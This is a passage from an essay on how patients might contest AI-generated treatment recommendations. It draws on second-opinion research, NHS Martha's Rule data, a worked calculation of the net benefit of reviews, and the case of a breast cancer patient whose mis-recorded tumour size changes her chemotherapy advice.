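In 2014, Velma Payne and colleagues published a review of research on second opinions that patients had requested. Most second opinions confirmed the original diagnosis or treatment, but between 10% and 62% led to a major change, depending on the study. Treatment advice changed more often than diagnoses did, as one would expect if doctors can agree about a disease but have different thresholds for treating it.

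A change isn't necessarily an improvement, and Payne's team found that researchers had generally not followed patients for long enough to establish which opinion was right. At the Mayo Clinic, Monica Van Such and colleagues (2017) studied 286 patients referred by primary care clinicians for further assessment. The final diagnosis was the same for 12%, more precise for 66% and distinctly different for 21%. A hospital shouldn't expect to change one in five diagnoses when patients ask, because the patients in this study had symptoms confusing enough to prompt a referral, and the later doctors often had more test results.

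Denise Garcia and colleagues (2018) studied a situation closer to Ruth's. They followed 70 women who took a breast cancer diagnosis to a specialist team in South Carolina for a second opinion, and the team changed the diagnosis for about 43% of them. The team had ordered additional scans and re-examined tissue, so some of the changes came from new evidence rather than from reconsidering the old evidence. The study was also small and included only women who had chosen to seek another opinion.

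The best evidence that another opinion improves accuracy comes from a study of breast biopsies in which every case had a reference diagnosis. Joann Elmore and colleagues (2016) used 115 pathologists' readings to simulate second opinions, with a third pathologist deciding whenever the first two disagreed. Getting a second opinion on every case reduced the proportion of wrong diagnoses from 24.7% to 18.1%, so nearly three-quarters of the errors remained. Both error rates are higher than they would be in practice because the set contained more difficult cases than a laboratory normally sees.

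None of these studies tested a review of an AI recommendation. They show that another look can change a plan quite often and can make a diagnosis more accurate, but Ruth can't tell from them how likely her reviewer is to be right.

### Martha's Rule

English hospitals have recently introduced Martha's Rule, which gives patients, relatives and staff the right to call for an urgent review by people outside the treating team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding. The rule takes its name from Martha Mills, a 13-year-old girl who developed sepsis during a hospital stay and died in 2021. Her family had raised concerns without getting an adequate response, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

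NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. Reviewers found acute deterioration in 4,336, or 32%. Of those, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. Together, these were nearly one in five of all calls. Another 3,340 calls were useful because they raised other clinical problems, such as a late test or a medication issue.

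The figures also allow a rough comparison with an algorithm. Nurses use an early warning score, which combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when to call for help. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls that turned out to involve deterioration. In 1,816 of these, or 81%, the score wouldn't have triggered a review. The call led to a transfer or another change in treatment for 1,248 of those 1,816 patients.

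This is good evidence that patients, families and staff notice things that a score misses, but it doesn't mean that the score misses 81% of deteriorating patients. The calls come from cases in which the score didn't trigger a review, because when it does, the family usually has no reason to call. NHS England advises caution because it didn't collect the data to compare methods of detecting deterioration. Nobody knows how many of the treatment changes would have happened anyway.

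Staff were more accurate than families or patients. Reviewers found deterioration after 60% of calls from staff, 29% of calls from families and 20% of calls from patients. Listening mainly to staff would still be a mistake, because families made 72% of the calls and accounted for most of the deterioration that reviewers found.

England had 1,180 Martha's Rule calls in March 2026, fewer than one for every 1,000 of its roughly 1.5 million monthly hospital admissions. This low rate may reassure hospitals that fear an easy route to review will overwhelm them, but the scheme was still expanding and most people didn't know about it. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), only 32% of 2,047 people surveyed knew about the rule, and people with a higher education were four times more likely to know. An interim evaluation found barriers for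 patients who were isolated, had cognitive impairments or faced language difficulties. It also found that hospitals needed to tell callers more clearly what had happened after their call.

Ruth couldn't use Martha's Rule to question her chemotherapy. *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, explains that the rule isn't a general second-opinion service and gives patients no right to a particular treatment. But a hospital could copy its design for decisions like hers. The patient would contact a reviewer independent of her team, without needing her doctor's permission, and someone would explain the outcome to her.

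### What would thirty reviews achieve?

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and patients contest 30 of them (all figures here are invented). Nine of the contested recommendations are wrong and 21 are sound. The reviewer corrects 6 of the wrong ones but also reverses 3 of the sound ones, so the number of correct decisions rises by 3.

In general, let n be the number of reviews and w the share of contested recommendations that are wrong. Let c be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of sound ones that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The net gain is

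n × [w × c − (1 − w) × f]

In the example, w is 0.3, c is two-thirds and f is one-seventh, so the gain is 30 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 3. With the same reviewer, the gain is positive only if w is above f ÷ (c + f), or about 18%. If a smaller share of the contested recommendations is wrong, reviews make things worse overall.

The result therefore depends heavily on why patients object. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of the 1,000 cases. If 30 patients objected at random, one or two of the contested recommendations would be wrong. On average, the reviewer would correct one mistake and introduce four, for a net loss of 3. If patients were very good at spotting mistakes, so that 18 of the 30 contested recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would correct 12 and introduce about 2, for a net gain of 10. If the reviewer checked all 1,000 cases, they would correct 33 mistakes and introduce about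 136, for a net loss of about 103.

A hospital can improve these results by helping patients object for good reasons. If it shows every patient the main facts behind her recommendation, more of the women with wrong data will come forward. The reviewer can check Ruth's statement that her surgeon measured 23 millimetres. A woman who says only "I don't trust computers" can also have a review, but the reviewer should be slower to reverse her recommendation on medical grounds, because she has given nothing to check. If the reviewer reversed only 1 of the 21 sound recommendations instead of 3, the net gain would rise from 3 to 5.

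Requiring a reason before granting a review would save time, but it would exclude patients who sense that something is wrong but can't say what, and it would favour confident, well-educated people. A better rule would be to ask for a reason but not require one.

At an hour each, 30 reviews would take an oncologist 30 hours, or 10 hours for each additional correct decision. That seems reasonable for a decision about chemotherapy. But individual objections can't replace testing the software, because 44 of its 50 mistakes would remain, 41 that nobody contested and 3 that the reviewer missed.

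The calculation also leaves out some benefits to patients. Eighteen of the 30 would hear from an independent doctor that the recommendation was sound, which might make chemotherapy easier to accept. And a patient like Marta doesn't need a reviewer's agreement to decline treatment, because she is the one who should judge whether refusing is right for her.

### When an objection has to wait, or can't work

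Some patients can't wait for a review. Yu points out that in a life-threatening emergency, a long disclosure or a choice between pathways could delay treatment. Li and colleagues would have clinicians document that consent had to wait, then complete the consent process as soon as possible afterwards. By then the patient can't reverse the treatment, but she can still correct her record before the next decision.

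Urgency doesn't always rule out a review. Ploug and Holm think that second opinions from AI might be especially useful in emergencies, when automation bias is more likely. Some human reviews are also fast enough for emergencies. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) describes a pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts, where people made 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026. Some of the reviews led to urgent surgery or intensive care, and the hospitals needed no extra clinical staff. Sixty-nine calls are too few to show how the scheme would cope with many more users.

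Other patients can't object because they are unconscious, confused or very young. Someone else then has to speak for them, and Yu notes that the patient's family, doctors and hospital may disagree about whether to use AI. A teenager may be happy with it when her parents aren't. It helps to separate facts from values. If Ruth had dementia, her daughter could report the tumour size just as well, and the hospital should check it whoever reports it. But if the daughter said chemotherapy wasn't worth the side effects, the doctors would need to know whether that was Ruth's view or the daughter's.

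A patient without relatives may have nobody to object for her. Martha's Rule partly addresses this by requiring staff to ask patients every day how they feel, and by letting staff request a review themselves. A cancer clinic could similarly have someone check the main facts for every patient who can't check them herself.

There may also be no adequate way to treat the patient without AI. Hatherley warns that as machine learning becomes part of scanners and other basic equipment, keeping a parallel system without it would take money from other care. According to Hatherley, Ploug and Holm accept that in such cases the right to refuse might be reduced to a right to demand less AI. The patient could still ask someone to check her data, repeat a test or run a different system. None of these would satisfy a patient who objects to AI on principle, so the hospital should tell her at the start that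 it has no adequate alternative, to save her from waiting weeks for one.

Delay can be harmful even when the case isn't an emergency. Mariana Chavez-MacGregor and colleagues (2016) studied nearly 25,000 women in California who had chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. Those who started more than 90 days after surgery had worse survival than those who started within 30 days, but the researchers found no such difference for women who started between 31 and 90 days. The study was observational, so women who started late may have differed in other ways. Delay also seemed to matter more for some types of tumour. Still, a week-long review is unlikely to harm Ruth if her surgery was recent, but a three-month review might.

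Someone also has to pay for the review. Ploug and Holm note that many health systems don't offer free second opinions, and that insurers set their own criteria for covering them. They suggest that funding should depend partly on how important the decision is and how likely the algorithm is to be wrong, and they accept that a right to contest must be proportional to its costs to others. If a hospital charged Ruth for the review, it would in effect be charging her to correct its own record.

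### Matching the review to the decision

Yu's proposal to scale protection to factors such as harm, reversibility and urgency would let a hospital focus its time on the decisions that matter most. An app that recommends an acne cream might need only a button for messaging a physician, because the patient can stop using the cream. A person should quickly check a repeat prescription for a blood thinner before the patient takes it. For chemotherapy, an independent oncologist should be available before the first infusion.

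These factors can conflict. A stroke is both very serious and very urgent, so the patient with the most at stake may have the least opportunity to object. Adapting protections to urgency shouldn't leave her less protected. Before an emergency, the hospital can test the software on patients like her and decide who may overrule it. Afterwards, the hospital can review her case automatically.

Whether a decision can be reversed also depends partly on timing. A woman can stop chemotherapy after one cycle, but she can't undo nerve damage that has already occurred. A hospital that withholds chemotherapy can still start it next week, but perhaps not next year. The review should therefore come before the irreversible step, whether that is an infusion or a missed deadline for starting one.

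Yu adds that a hospital would need data to know whether such safeguards work. It could record how many patients object, how long they wait, how often the reviewer changes the plan, and what happens to the patients afterwards. It should also examine a sample of recommendations that nobody contested.

### What happens to Ruth

The second oncologist opens the pathology report, finds a measurement of 23 millimetres and corrects the record. Ruth's predicted risk falls from 20% to 12%. The software recommends chemotherapy only above 15%, so it now advises against treatment. A hurried reviewer might cancel the infusion and close the case.

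Correcting the measurement would replace a recommendation that was right for her with one that is wrong for her, because 12% is still above her own threshold of 10%.

So the reviewer has to ask her whether she still wants chemotherapy after hearing the new figures. If she does, it can start on the original date, and the oncologist should record both the correct measurement and her reason for going ahead. Otherwise the next doctor who opens her file will see a recommendation against chemotherapy and may assume that someone overlooked it.
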